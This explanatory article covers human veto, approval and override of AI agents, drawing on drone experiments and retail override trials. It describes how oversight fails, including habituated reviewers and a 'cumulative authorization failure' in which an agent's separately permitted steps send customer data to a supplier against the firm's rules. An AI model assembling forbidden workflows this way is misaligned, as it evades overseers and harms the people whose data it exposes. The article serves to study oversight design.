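# Human Veto and Override of AI Agents: How Triggers, Information and Timing Decide Whether Oversight Helps

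## What a human veto is and when it should help

An AI agent is software that takes actions by itself, such as running commands, sending messages or placing orders. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but an agent's mistakes can change things outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or placing an order. Developers therefore often give a person, called the operator, a veto, which is the power to block an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the most common safeguard for agents as the approval prompt, in which the agent pauses and asks a person to confirm its next action.

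People were overseeing automated systems in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production long before language models existed, and researchers have studied how well they do it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They also warn that overseers can miss errors, fail to act on the errors they see, or add errors of their own. Whether a veto helps is therefore an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on whether overseers correct more errors than they add.

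### From approval to takeover

Suppose an agent handles a small firm's correspondence. It has drafted an email promising a customer a full refund and is about to send it.

Under prior approval, the agent sends the email only if the operator says yes. Under a veto window, the agent sends it after a set time, say ten minutes, unless the operator says no. Both designs can show the operator the same draft, but they differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is at lunch, prior approval keeps the customer waiting, while the veto window lets the promise go out before the operator has read it.

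A veto stops the email but leaves open what should happen instead. An override replaces the system's decision with the operator's own, as when the operator changes the full refund to a partial one and lets the agent send that. In a takeover, the operator stops the agent and finishes the correspondence personally. Some products offer several of these powers. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a user approve a proposed action, reject it (a veto) or edit it (an override), according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

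The distinction between acting only after a human approves and acting unless a human objects goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Their scale of automation has ten levels, and *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reproduces it in full. A condensed version follows.

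| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action; a takeover returns the task to this level |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a shortlist, or a single suggestion | Choosing and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Prior approval |
| 6 | Carries it out after a limited time for a veto | A veto window |
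| 7–9 | Acts first, then reports always, on request, or at its own discretion | Repair after the fact |
| 10 | Decides and acts regardless of the operator | Nothing |

Engineers also call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". Cummings and Mitchell use these names in their experiment with simulated drones.

According to Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale's makers meant it to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it as guidance for design. The scale also leaves out most of what determines an outcome, so level 5 is not always safer than a higher level. An operator at level 5 who approves every request without reading it produces the same actions as a machine at level 10, only later. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that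 an available takeover button does not prove effective control.

### The condition for a useful check

A check is worth having when the firm's expected loss is lower with it than without it. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong. Wrong actions include mistakes and overreach, meaning actions beyond the agent's task, such as emailing the customer's employer. Let L be the loss if nobody stops a wrong action, and r the share of that loss that the operator can still avoid when the veto takes effect.

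Of the actions shown to the operator, the operator blocks a share h of the wrong ones (the catch rate) and a share f of the right ones (the false veto rate). Let B be the harm from blocking a right action, such as a delayed reply, and c the burden of one check, mostly the operator's time.

Without a check the expected loss per action is p·L. With a check, a wrong action slips past the operator with probability p·(1−h) and costs the full L. With probability p·h the operator blocks it, and the firm loses only the part that is already beyond rescue, (1−r)·L. With probability (1−p)·f the operator blocks a right action, at cost B. The firm pays c every time. Subtracting the expected loss with the check from p·L leaves the net gain per check:

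gain = p·h·r·L − (1−p)·f·B − c

The check pays when the gain is positive, that is, when

p·h·r·L > (1−p)·f·B + c

This applies the expected-value reasoning that Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* for a related problem, whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion combines the chances of misses and false alarms for each, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

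An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. Suppose a wrong email costs 1,000, blocking a correct email costs 20, and each check costs 1. Operators block 5% of correct emails, so f is 0.05, and they veto emails before they are sent, so r is 1. An attentive operator catches 80% of wrong emails, while another catches 15%, perhaps because of habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt seen repeatedly.

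| Chance that the action is wrong (p) | Catch rate (h) | Loss prevented | Cost of false vetoes | Cost of the check | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 16.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | +14.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | +1.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.85 |

When one email in fifty is wrong, both operators are worth having, though the inattentive one only barely, and when one in a thousand is wrong, neither is. Solving the condition for p gives the break-even error rate, (f·B + c) / (h·r·L + f·B), which is about one wrong email in 400 for the attentive operator and one in 75 for the inattentive one. A better agent can therefore make a useful prompt wasteful even if the operator's behaviour doesn't change. Higher stakes have the opposite effect. If a wrong action costs 100,000 instead of 1,000, the last row of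 the table changes from a small loss to a gain of about 13 per check.

A model that omits the catch rate can lead to the wrong decision about when to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. That harm grows as more actions go unreviewed, because errors build on earlier errors. In the paper's illustration, an agent whose expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost should run 78% of its actions without review. At a ratio of 0.8 the unreviewed share falls to 8%, and once the harm exceeds the review cost it falls to zero. This compounding of errors matters, and the single-email condition omits it. But the model assigns no harm to reviewed actions, which assumes that the reviewer catches every error. In the email example, if p is 0.002, the expected harm is 2 and a check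 costs 1, so under the model the firm should review every email. With an operator who catches 15% of the bad emails and blocks 5% of the good ones, the firm would lose about 1.7 per email reviewed.

### Why the catch rate is half a measure

An operator can easily raise their catch rate by becoming more suspicious. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that without a limit or penalty on false alarms, rejecting everything would detect every error. In the email example with p at 0.02, an operator who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but loses the firm 0.6 per email.

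A person's catch rate depends on both sensitivity and criterion, which signal detection theory, a psychological theory of how people pick out signals from noise, measures separately. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong actions from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of a fault a person needs before objecting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, and concludes that a test that counts only caught errors rewards people for being suspicious. It proposes including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, and counting how often people change the true ones.

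The theory also gives the best criterion for given costs, which is to block an email when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by a factor of more than (1−p)·B / (p·r·L). This factor is about 1 when p is 0.02, so the slightest suspicion justifies a block, but it rises to about 20 when p is 0.001. An operator who adjusts sensibly to a more reliable agent will therefore let more doubtful cases through and catch a smaller share of the remaining wrong actions. A low catch rate is not enough to diagnose automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's decision without enough checking, because it can also come from a reasonable reading of the odds.

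Measuring either rate requires knowing which actions were wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting known faults among the items under review and tracking how many the reviewer finds. As a cruder check, it suggests looking for operators who never override a machine known to make errors, since they are not reviewing at all. What counts as a missed error or a false veto also depends partly on who judges the action. When reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement reached 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

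### What the trigger, the information and the timing change

A trigger is the rule or event that brings an action to the operator's attention, and escalation is handing over the case once a trigger fires. The simplest trigger fires on every action, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security* lists products with such a mode. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more selective rule, in which the agent escalates when the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when it costs more than the agent may spend alone.

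A good trigger raises p in the condition above for the actions that the operator sees. Suppose the agent that gets one email in a thousand wrong has a trigger that flags 5% of all emails, including 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 emails, the trigger flags 500, which include 9 of the 10 wrong ones, so p in the flagged group is 9/500, or 0.018. At that p, even the operator with a catch rate of 0.15 gains about 0.7 per check. Checking the 500 flagged emails gains the firm about 360, whereas checking all 10,000 would have lost it about 18,500.

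Even with this gain, more than eight of every ten wrong emails still go out. One never reaches the operator, who catches between one and two of the other nine. With the same trigger and a catch rate of 0.8, the operator would stop about seven. A selective trigger therefore makes review by an inattentive operator worthwhile, but it does not improve the operator's catch rate.

Selection may also improve attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares two hypothetical guards for the same coding agent, one that asks the reviewer five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The first reviewer reads each request carefully. The second is tired by the three-hundredth harmless request and ready to approve a malicious one. If that is right, h falls as the number of prompts rises, and each unnecessary check makes later checks less reliable. A trigger can also select by stakes, as the rules about irreversible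 and expensive actions do, so that the operator reviews actions with a larger L. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them, and likewise proposes human decisions at defined points that match the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

The information shown to the operator affects both h and f. The draft of the refund email may look flawless on its own, and the operator needs the order history to notice that the customer has already had a refund. Many agents can supply a trace, which records their steps and stated reasons, but a longer trace helps only if the relevant line stands out. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the right information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether the overseer interprets it correctly. A failure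 at any of these points lowers the catch rate, and misinterpretation can also raise the false veto rate.

Sometimes the pending action shows no sign of the fault. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes what it calls a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that is acceptable by itself completes a sequence the user has forbidden. For example, an agent might have separate permissions to open a customer list, summarise it and email a supplier, even though the firm forbids sending customer data to suppliers. An operator who sees only the last email, with an innocent-looking attachment, has little evidence of the violation. Showing the operator the earlier steps as well would help more than closer scrutiny of the email.

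Timing affects r, the share of the loss that a veto can still avoid. Before the refund email leaves, a veto avoids the whole loss. A minute later, the customer has a written promise, and the operator can at best send an awkward correction. For the attentive operator and a p of 0.02, the check stops being worthwhile once less than about 12% of the loss is still avoidable. Zhu and Cai list late prompts among the ways approval fails, along with prompts that are too frequent or too technical. The length of the veto window affects h. If the window is too short, h falls even though r is still 1, because the operator could prevent the loss but has no time to spot it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* says the window should exceed the time a competent reviewer needs, and suggests comparing it with the median review time.

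### Better than what?

The condition compares an agent under a veto with the same agent running alone. This is the right comparison for a firm that already uses the agent and is deciding whether to add an operator. A firm whose staff still write every email should instead compare the agent under a veto with a person working alone. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same arrangement.

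In the invented example, an agent that gets one email in a thousand wrong costs the firm 1 per email in expected losses. An inattentive operator with a veto raises this to 2.85, so adding the veto is a mistake. But if a person writing alone gets one email in a hundred wrong, the cost is 10 per email before counting working time, and the agent with a veto looks like a good investment. Comparing the veto with the agent alone and with a person alone can also give the opposite conflict. An agent that gets one email in fifty wrong costs 20 per email, and an attentive operator reduces this to about 6, but a careful person who gets four in a thousand wrong would have cost 4, leaving aside the time spent writing.

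Real studies show the same split. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They report differences as Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations to make different tasks comparable. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found the same pattern. It uses "human augmentation" for an improvement on the person alone and "synergy" for an improvement on both the person alone and the AI alone.

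These averages cover many forms of collaboration, not just vetoes, and results vary widely between experiments. Perhaps more telling for the study of vetoes, only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the 2026 data come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped the person, but not whether the person helped the AI.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyses seven medical studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In four of the studies, the final decisions were more accurate than the clinicians alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Radiologists reading knee MRI scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. They did worse than the AI because, when they overrode it and kept their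 own diagnosis, they were wrong 238 times and right 202 times. The paper proves that when the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision differs from the AI's only where the person disagreed, the combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones.

The other three studies met that standard. Endoscopists judging video clips of colorectal lesions were right 77% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 80% of the time. The endoscopists overrode the AI correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. In a small study of spinal X-rays, accuracy was 79% for orthopaedists alone, 78% for the AI alone, and 88% for the two together.

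Counting right and wrong overrides treats both mistakes as equally serious, which may not suit a veto. In the best row of the email example, the operator is attentive and one email in fifty is wrong. Out of 1,000 emails, the operator rightly blocks 16 and wrongly blocks 49. Accuracy falls from 98% for the agent alone to 94.7% with the veto, so by that measure the operator does harm. Yet the expected loss falls from 20,000 to about 6,000, because the loss from a wrong email is fifty times the loss from a delayed one. If the two losses were equal, the operator would make things worse. A study that reports only overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the veto helps in practice. To judge that, a reader also needs the catch rate, the false veto rate and some estimate of the loss from each mistake.

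## Four simulated drones: approving each action or vetoing within a time limit

Long before language models acted as agents, engineers used simulated military drones to compare prior approval with a veto window. They wanted one person to supervise several aircraft, so they had to decide which actions the aircraft could take without waiting for that person. Two teams' results seem to conflict. Prior approval beat the veto window in a study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), but the veto window had the best overall results in a 2005 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

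### The MIT experiment

Cummings and Mitchell describe the MIT experiment in a short paper, and *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the full account. Twelve people took part, ten men and two women aged 20 to 42. Nine were reserve officer trainees or serving air force officers, and nine had some experience as pilots. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person supervised four drones that had 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets.

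The drones flew their planned routes without help. The operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened and, at three of the four levels of automation, also armed and fired the weapons. Each target had a ten-second slot for arming followed by a twenty-second slot for firing. If the drone had not fired by the end of the second slot, it missed the target.

| Level | Place on Sheridan and Verplank's scale | What the screen offered | Who armed and fired |
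|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of targets, deadlines and arrival times | The operator |
| Passive | 2 | The same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and delays suggested | The operator |
| Super active | 6 | The timeline, with a countdown before each action | The computer, unless the operator vetoed |

Three people used each level. Each person completed a calm session with 7 unexpected changes, such as a new target or a failed drone, and a busy session with 13. The researchers scored each session from 0 to 1,000, giving points for destroyed targets and completed damage checks and deducting points for wrong strikes, enemy hits and late returns. They also measured workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next) and how long drones waited for attention. They counted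 how often a drone destroyed a target that commanders had already cancelled.

At the super active level, every arming and every firing triggered a request. A box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand, showing the target, the action and a countdown. When a target was cancelled, a red message appeared in a separate chat window and a sound played. To use the veto well, an operator had to match the message to the right box before the countdown ended.

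### Better scores, but some wrong strikes

In the busy session, operators with a veto window scored significantly higher than those at the active level (p = 0.032, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the levels made no difference). The veto-window group did not score significantly higher than the manual or passive groups. In the calm session, no level differed clearly from the others.

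The veto window had a clearer advantage in waiting time, the total time during which at least one drone needed the operator's attention. Waiting time differed between the levels (p-value 0.018) and was shortest with the veto window. Observers rated operators with the veto window highest for understanding the current situation, but no better than the others at predicting what came next. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators had more time to watch the map because the computer did the arming and firing.

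The active level did worst, for a reason unrelated to vetoes. Its display highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, and operators responded by asking commanders to postpone deadlines. The simulation granted a request made t seconds before the deadline with probability 1 − e^(−t/450), which is about 49% with five minutes left and 12% with one minute left. Operators didn't know the formula and often kept asking until the last moment while other drones waited.

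Despite its good result, the veto-window group destroyed more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups. Across all levels, operators had nominally 60 chances to make this error and made it eight times, once in the calm session and seven times in the busy one. Cummings and Mitchell see the veto-window group's errors as possible automation bias, meaning that the operators may have let the computer fire without checking its targets against the latest orders.

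The way operators cancelled strikes offers some support for that reading. The veto-window group correctly stopped an arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto box five times, and the other eight times they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators saw planning as their own job and firing as the computer's, and so hesitated to interfere with it. But they also take the choice of the longer method as a sign that these operators understood the problem well.

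The evidence for automation bias is weak. Wrong strikes did not differ significantly between the levels (p-value 0.878), and the manual group, who pressed the buttons to arm and fire, made the most. This group had no automatic firing, so excessive trust in it cannot explain their errors. Mitchell and colleagues attribute these errors to a heavy workload and a scanning routine that had become automatic. Requiring people to start each strike evidently did not ensure that they checked the target.

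The experiment also had no prior-approval level (level 5), because the team thought it too similar to level 6. Both papers treat the active level as the nearest equivalent, but at that level the computer suggested changes to the schedule and the operator carried out every strike. The poor result at the active level is therefore weak evidence about prior approval.

### When prior approval came out ahead

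Ruff, Narayanan and Draper tested both designs, along with manual control. According to McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones and had to find three enemy targets and one friendly one while avoiding enemy fire. The automated advice was correct either 100% or 95% of the time.

Prior approval gave the highest mission efficiency, defined as enemy targets destroyed per missile fired. The veto window did about as well as manual control. Participants noticed false alarms in the advice more often under prior approval. They also rated their own situation awareness higher under prior approval, and their ratings were especially low when they had a veto window and imperfect advice. But the extra checking took effort, and participants with imperfect advice rated prior approval as more work than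 the veto window.

Ruff and a larger team ran two follow-up experiments in 2004 and found no such advantage. In the first, participants supervised two or four drones while software helped them judge images and change routes. The veto window lasted 40 seconds for images and 15 seconds for routes. Performance under the two designs did not differ consistently. Participants often carried out the software's recommendation before the countdown ended, which in effect turned the veto window into prior approval. They did so less often with four drones than with two, so the software acted on its own more often with four.

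In the second experiment, every participant supervised four drones and the team varied the time limit. Shortening it to 15 seconds for images and 10 seconds for routes raised the workload and worsened performance on both tasks. Participants worked faster than under any other condition, probably because they felt rushed, but the software still acted on its own more often.

### What happens when the operator is busy

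Suppose an operator is steering one drone around a new threat when a second drone prepares to strike a cancelled target. The operator has 30 seconds to veto the strike, and the countdown starts whether or not they are looking. They finish the new route after 35 seconds, by which time the second drone has fired. The system treated the lack of a veto as approval, although the operator never decided that the strike was right.

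Under prior approval, the second drone would have circled until the operator answered, and the cancelled target would have survived. But a drone with a valid target would also have circled and missed its twenty-second firing slot.

Such delays were common at the MIT levels where the operator had to start each strike, because a drone that reached a target circled there until the operator intervened. One overloaded operator tried to manage all four drones at once, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Another concentrated on fewer drones at a time, missed three targets and did better overall. Neglecting some drones is a reasonable way to cope when they wait for orders, but riskier when they fire unless vetoed.

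The condition for a useful check from the previous section can be extended to compare the two designs. As before, p is the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, h the catch rate, f the false veto rate and B the cost of a false veto. Let q be the chance that the operator deals with a request in time, and D the cost when a right action gets no answer and lapses. Assume that a timely veto prevents the whole loss and that the operator judges equally well in both designs. The expected losses per action are then:

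veto window: p·(1 − q·h)·L + (1−p)·q·f·B

prior approval: p·q·(1−h)·L + (1−p)·[q·f·B + (1−q)·D]

Subtracting the second from the first gives the extra loss from using a veto window:

(1−q)·[p·L − (1−p)·D]

Prior approval is therefore better when p·L is greater than (1−p)·D, meaning that an unanswered request would on average do more harm by going ahead than by lapsing. A heavier workload for the operator lowers q, which makes the choice of design matter more but doesn't change which design is better. If the operator answers every request in time, q is 1 and both designs lead to the same loss. This fits the first experiment of 2004, in which participants often acted before the countdown ended and the designs performed about equally.

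In the refund example, sending a wrong email costs 1,000 and failing to send a correct one costs 20. If one email in fifty is wrong, an email that nobody reviews costs an average of 20 under the veto window and 19.6 under the approval design, so the two almost tie. If only one in a thousand is wrong, the averages are 1 and about 20, and the veto window is better.

Assuming equal judgement under both methods may overrate the veto window, because participants in the 2002 study noticed more false alarms under prior approval. But a growing queue of requests may lead a busy operator to approve them unread, and then prior approval loses its advantage.

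### Why the results differed

Both teams tested four drones, so the number of drones cannot explain the conflict. It is also a poor measure of workload. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) had five experienced operators monitor the technical health of simulated drones. With five drones and a paper checklist, operators took about five minutes to check one drone. After the researchers put all the drones' data on one screen and marked abnormal values, each check took two minutes, even with ten drones.

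Reliability explains part of the difference. The advice in the 2002 study was sometimes wrong, so operators who looked closely could find errors. The MIT software followed the same firing rules as a human operator, and its wrong strikes happened because orders had changed. But the 2004 experiments included software that was right only 75% of the time, and the first of them still showed no consistent difference between the designs. People may also respond to unreliable automation by checking it more. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reports that participants took longer to plan routes when the level of automation was high, because they were checking its imperfect suggestions.

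Time pressure can favour either approving each action or vetoing within a time limit. In the MIT simulation, missions ran about four times faster than real ones, and a strike that came seconds late earned nothing. Automatic firing helped because operators who were busy elsewhere could forget to fire a weapon. In the second experiment of 2004, the time pressure came from the veto window itself, and people performed worse when it was shorter. A short deadline makes waiting for approval more harmful, but it also leaves less time to find a reason for a veto.

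In the MIT experiment, drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention, a delay that a faster computer cannot remove. These lapses accounted for 63% of waiting time in the calm session and 72% in the busy one. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates that such lapses reduce the number of drones one person can handle by 36%, even with a veto window.

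The strongest explanation is probably that the teams valued mistakes differently. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper divided targets destroyed by missiles fired, so wasted missiles lowered the score but slow decisions did not. The MIT score rewarded meeting deadlines. Destroying an average target earned 45 points, and destroying a cancelled one lost 45. With L and D both at 45, prior approval scores better under the formula only if more than half of the unanswered strikes are wrong.

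Far fewer targets were wrong in the MIT missions. Commanders cancelled nominally two in the calm session and three in the busy one, while the drones were meant to destroy 19. At those rates, a wrong strike would have to be roughly five to ten times as bad as a missed target before prior approval became the better design. Killing friendly troops could easily be that bad. Cummings and Mitchell therefore conclude that a veto window may suit reconnaissance but may be unacceptable for releasing weapons, even though it performed better overall.

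These experiments all used simulated drones, and they don't show how the two designs compare for current AI agents. Many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email or editing a file, can wait much longer than a missile strike, which lowers D and favours prior approval. But the agent's operator may be in a meeting or asleep rather than at a control station. That lowers q, so the choice between the two designs would matter more than it did for the drone operators.

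## Restocking vending machines: limiting how many decisions workers may override

Unlike the drone operators, who had seconds to judge one strike, workers who restock vending machines face many small decisions that are neither urgent nor dangerous. Their difficulty is choosing which ones to override. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether workers choose better when they may override only a few.

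The experiment took place at a major Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and about 4,000 products. The retailer's AI system sets the restocking quantities. In a downward override, the worker replaces the system's quantity with a smaller one. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups.

| Group | What workers could change | Effect on inventory | Effect on sales |
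|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | Nothing | Baseline | Baseline |
| Free overrides | As many quantities as they liked | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| Limited overrides | At most two downward overrides per machine | −1.28% | No harm |

Compared with the AI alone, workers who could override it freely reduced the stock in the machines but also sold less. Workers with limited overrides achieved about two-thirds of that reduction without losing sales.

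Unrestricted overrides had some benefit, because lower stock ties up less money and leaves fewer goods to expire. But an example with invented numbers suggests that the lost profit outweighed this benefit. Suppose a machine holds goods worth 500, sells 1,000 a month and earns a gross margin of 30%. A 1.19% fall in sales costs 3.57 a month in profit, while a 1.95% cut in inventory removes goods worth 9.75. The cut makes up for the lost profit only if keeping goods in the machine costs more than a third of their value every month. The cost might come close to that for fresh sandwiches, but not for canned drinks.

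The limit helped most with experienced workers, high-incentive products and products in the growth stage, which are fairly new and have rising sales. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a personalised version of the policy and estimated that it would raise the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but no worker in the three groups worked under that version. The 9.1% is not comparable with the 1.19% in the table because it measures the probability of a sale, not sales volume. Simulations of this kind tend to overestimate gains when they pick the best rule for each group partly because of chance differences in the data. Only another randomised trial could show how much of the 9.1% increase would occur in practice.

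### Why a limit can help

A limit on overrides seems unable to help, because a worker who judges well would make every worthwhile override and the limit could only prevent some of them.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out what a good decision-maker would do with a fixed budget of overrides. The person has K overrides to spend over T decisions, and a standard rule settles every decision that the person leaves alone. At each decision the person sees Δ, the gain from overriding, and must either spend an override or save it. Let V(τ, k) be the best total the person can expect with τ decisions and k overrides left. The best policy is to override when

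Δ ≥ V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1)

The right-hand side is the value of having one more override later. With two decisions and one override, it is the expected gain from overriding the second decision. If gains are spread evenly between 4 and 6, the threshold is 5, and the person uses the override on the first decision about half the time. If 99 gains in 100 are worth 1 and the hundredth is worth 1,000, the threshold is about 11, so the person passes up a gain of 1 on the first decision in case the second offers 1,000.

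Multiplying every gain by ten also multiplies the threshold by ten, so the person's behaviour does not change. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, how often the ideal person overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size. The person saves overrides when rare gains are enormous, but uses them early and routinely when gains are much alike.

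The paper compares the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer. They had no scoring formula, so the researchers reconstructed the usual rule with a decision tree and counted departures from it as overrides. When a household would usually get transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker denied it were about 5% lower for each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. People seem to adjust their overrides to scarcity, but Pokharel and colleagues treat this result as a consistency check because other theories predict it too.

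In this model a higher limit on overrides is never worse, because an override never causes a loss. The vending result therefore requires that some of the overrides workers made without a limit did harm. Suppose a worker wants to change six quantities in one machine, and the true gains would be +8, +5, +1, −3, −6 and −7. Making all six changes loses 2. If the limit is two, a worker who can tell which changes matter most gains 13. A worker who picks two at random loses 0.67 on average, which is better than losing 2 only because there are fewer changes. A worker who feels surest about the two worst changes loses 13, and so does worse than with no limit.

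Zhao and colleagues' proposed explanation is that workers with a limit keep their valuable overrides and drop the rest. The valuable ones draw on private information, which is what the worker knows but the system's data do not contain. A worker might know, for instance, that the office beside a machine will close for a fortnight. With unlimited overrides, the worker changes that machine's quantities and also several others on a hunch. A limit of two gives the worker a reason not to act on the hunches. The limit therefore serves part of the purpose of a trigger, but the worker picks the decisions that deserve attention instead of a rule doing so. It also costs almost nothing to introduce, because the retailer needs neither a new algorithm nor extra training.

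### Overrides without private information

Studies at other retailers suggest why managers make harmful overrides. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) covers seven clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara, where software recommended markdowns and country managers could set different prices. A pilot had raised revenue by almost 6%, but after the full introduction managers often ignored the recommendations. They paid more attention to how fast stock was selling than to revenue, the actual goal. Each additional week that a product needed to sell out was associated with a 2.3% higher probability of departing from the recommendation. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional price to set was associated with a 6.8% higher probability, perhaps because a heavier workload sent managers back to their old rule of thumb. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency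 to follow the software more when they had more prices to set.

If vending workers watched stock more closely than sales, that would explain why the free group had less inventory and fewer purchases. Their incentives could also explain it. According to *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, managers in a supermarket chain consistently modified the orders an automated system advised, and one possible reason is that their incentives differed from the system's aim of minimising cost.

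Zara tried to reduce poor overrides by changing what managers saw. Displaying the revenue measure that the software was maximising had no significant effect. When Zara also added a reference point for judging whether a figure was good or poor, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%. A firm can reduce poor overrides without limiting how many are allowed, at least where the cause is a misleading display. Limiting overrides also has a long history. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which reports a survey of 149 forecasters, lists limits on judgemental adjustments among the basic principles that many organisations neglected.

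### Better overrides or merely fewer?

A limit can reduce harm because workers may choose their overrides better, or because they may make fewer overrides of the same poor quality. Comparing total sales between the groups cannot separate these explanations, so the researchers also estimated a local average treatment effect. Here, this is the average effect of an override on the products that workers overrode when random assignment gave them the chance.

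The calculation divides the difference in outcomes between two groups by the difference in how often they override:

effect per override = (average sales with overrides − average sales without) / (share of products overridden − 0)

The zero is there because the comparison group could not override anything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each group handles 1,000 products that would each sell 10 units. Workers who can override freely change 200 quantities, and sales fall by 1.19%, or 119 units, which is about 0.6 units per override. Workers with the limit change 60 quantities and sales do not fall, so the effect per override is zero. If the second group had picked its 60 at random from the same 200, sales would have fallen by about 36 units, or 0.36%. Better choices would account for the difference between that 0.36% fall and no fall.

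Zhao and colleagues report that these estimates confirm the selection of better products. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than comparing workers who override often with workers who don't, since the two groups may differ in skill, route or attitude.

The estimate assumes, though, that assignment to a group affects sales only through the overrides. That would be false if workers who spend time changing quantities restock less carefully, or if workers who aren't allowed to change any lose interest in the job. Products in the same machine also compete with each other. If a worker cuts the cola and customers buy lemonade instead, an analysis of the cola alone exaggerates the loss.

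The average effect per override depends on both which products workers choose and how much they change the quantities. A worker limited to two overrides may think longer about each or change the quantity by a different amount. The limited group achieved two-thirds of the free group's reduction in inventory, so if it made far fewer overrides, each must have removed more stock on average. The average also doesn't show why workers chose those overrides. Dropping a bad habit would raise it just as much as using private information, but the strong results for experienced workers and newer products fit the second explanation well.

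The estimate is local, which also restricts its use in setting policy. It describes the products that workers chose to change under this particular limit. It gives no direct evidence on a limit of one or five, or on errors too rare to come up during the experiment.

### Car parts: useful vetoes on new products

An earlier experiment shows more clearly where private information comes from. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a retailer of replacement car parts that used a data-driven tool to pick weak products to remove from particular stores. The company's merchants could veto a removal, and they rejected more than half of the tool's choices, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

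The company wanted to know whether the merchants' vetoes reflected pride or good information. For 12 months, it ignored their vetoes in a random sample of about 15% of stores for each product and followed them in the rest. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

The merchants' vetoes reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it by more than 23% for growth-stage products but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range and so dominated the average.

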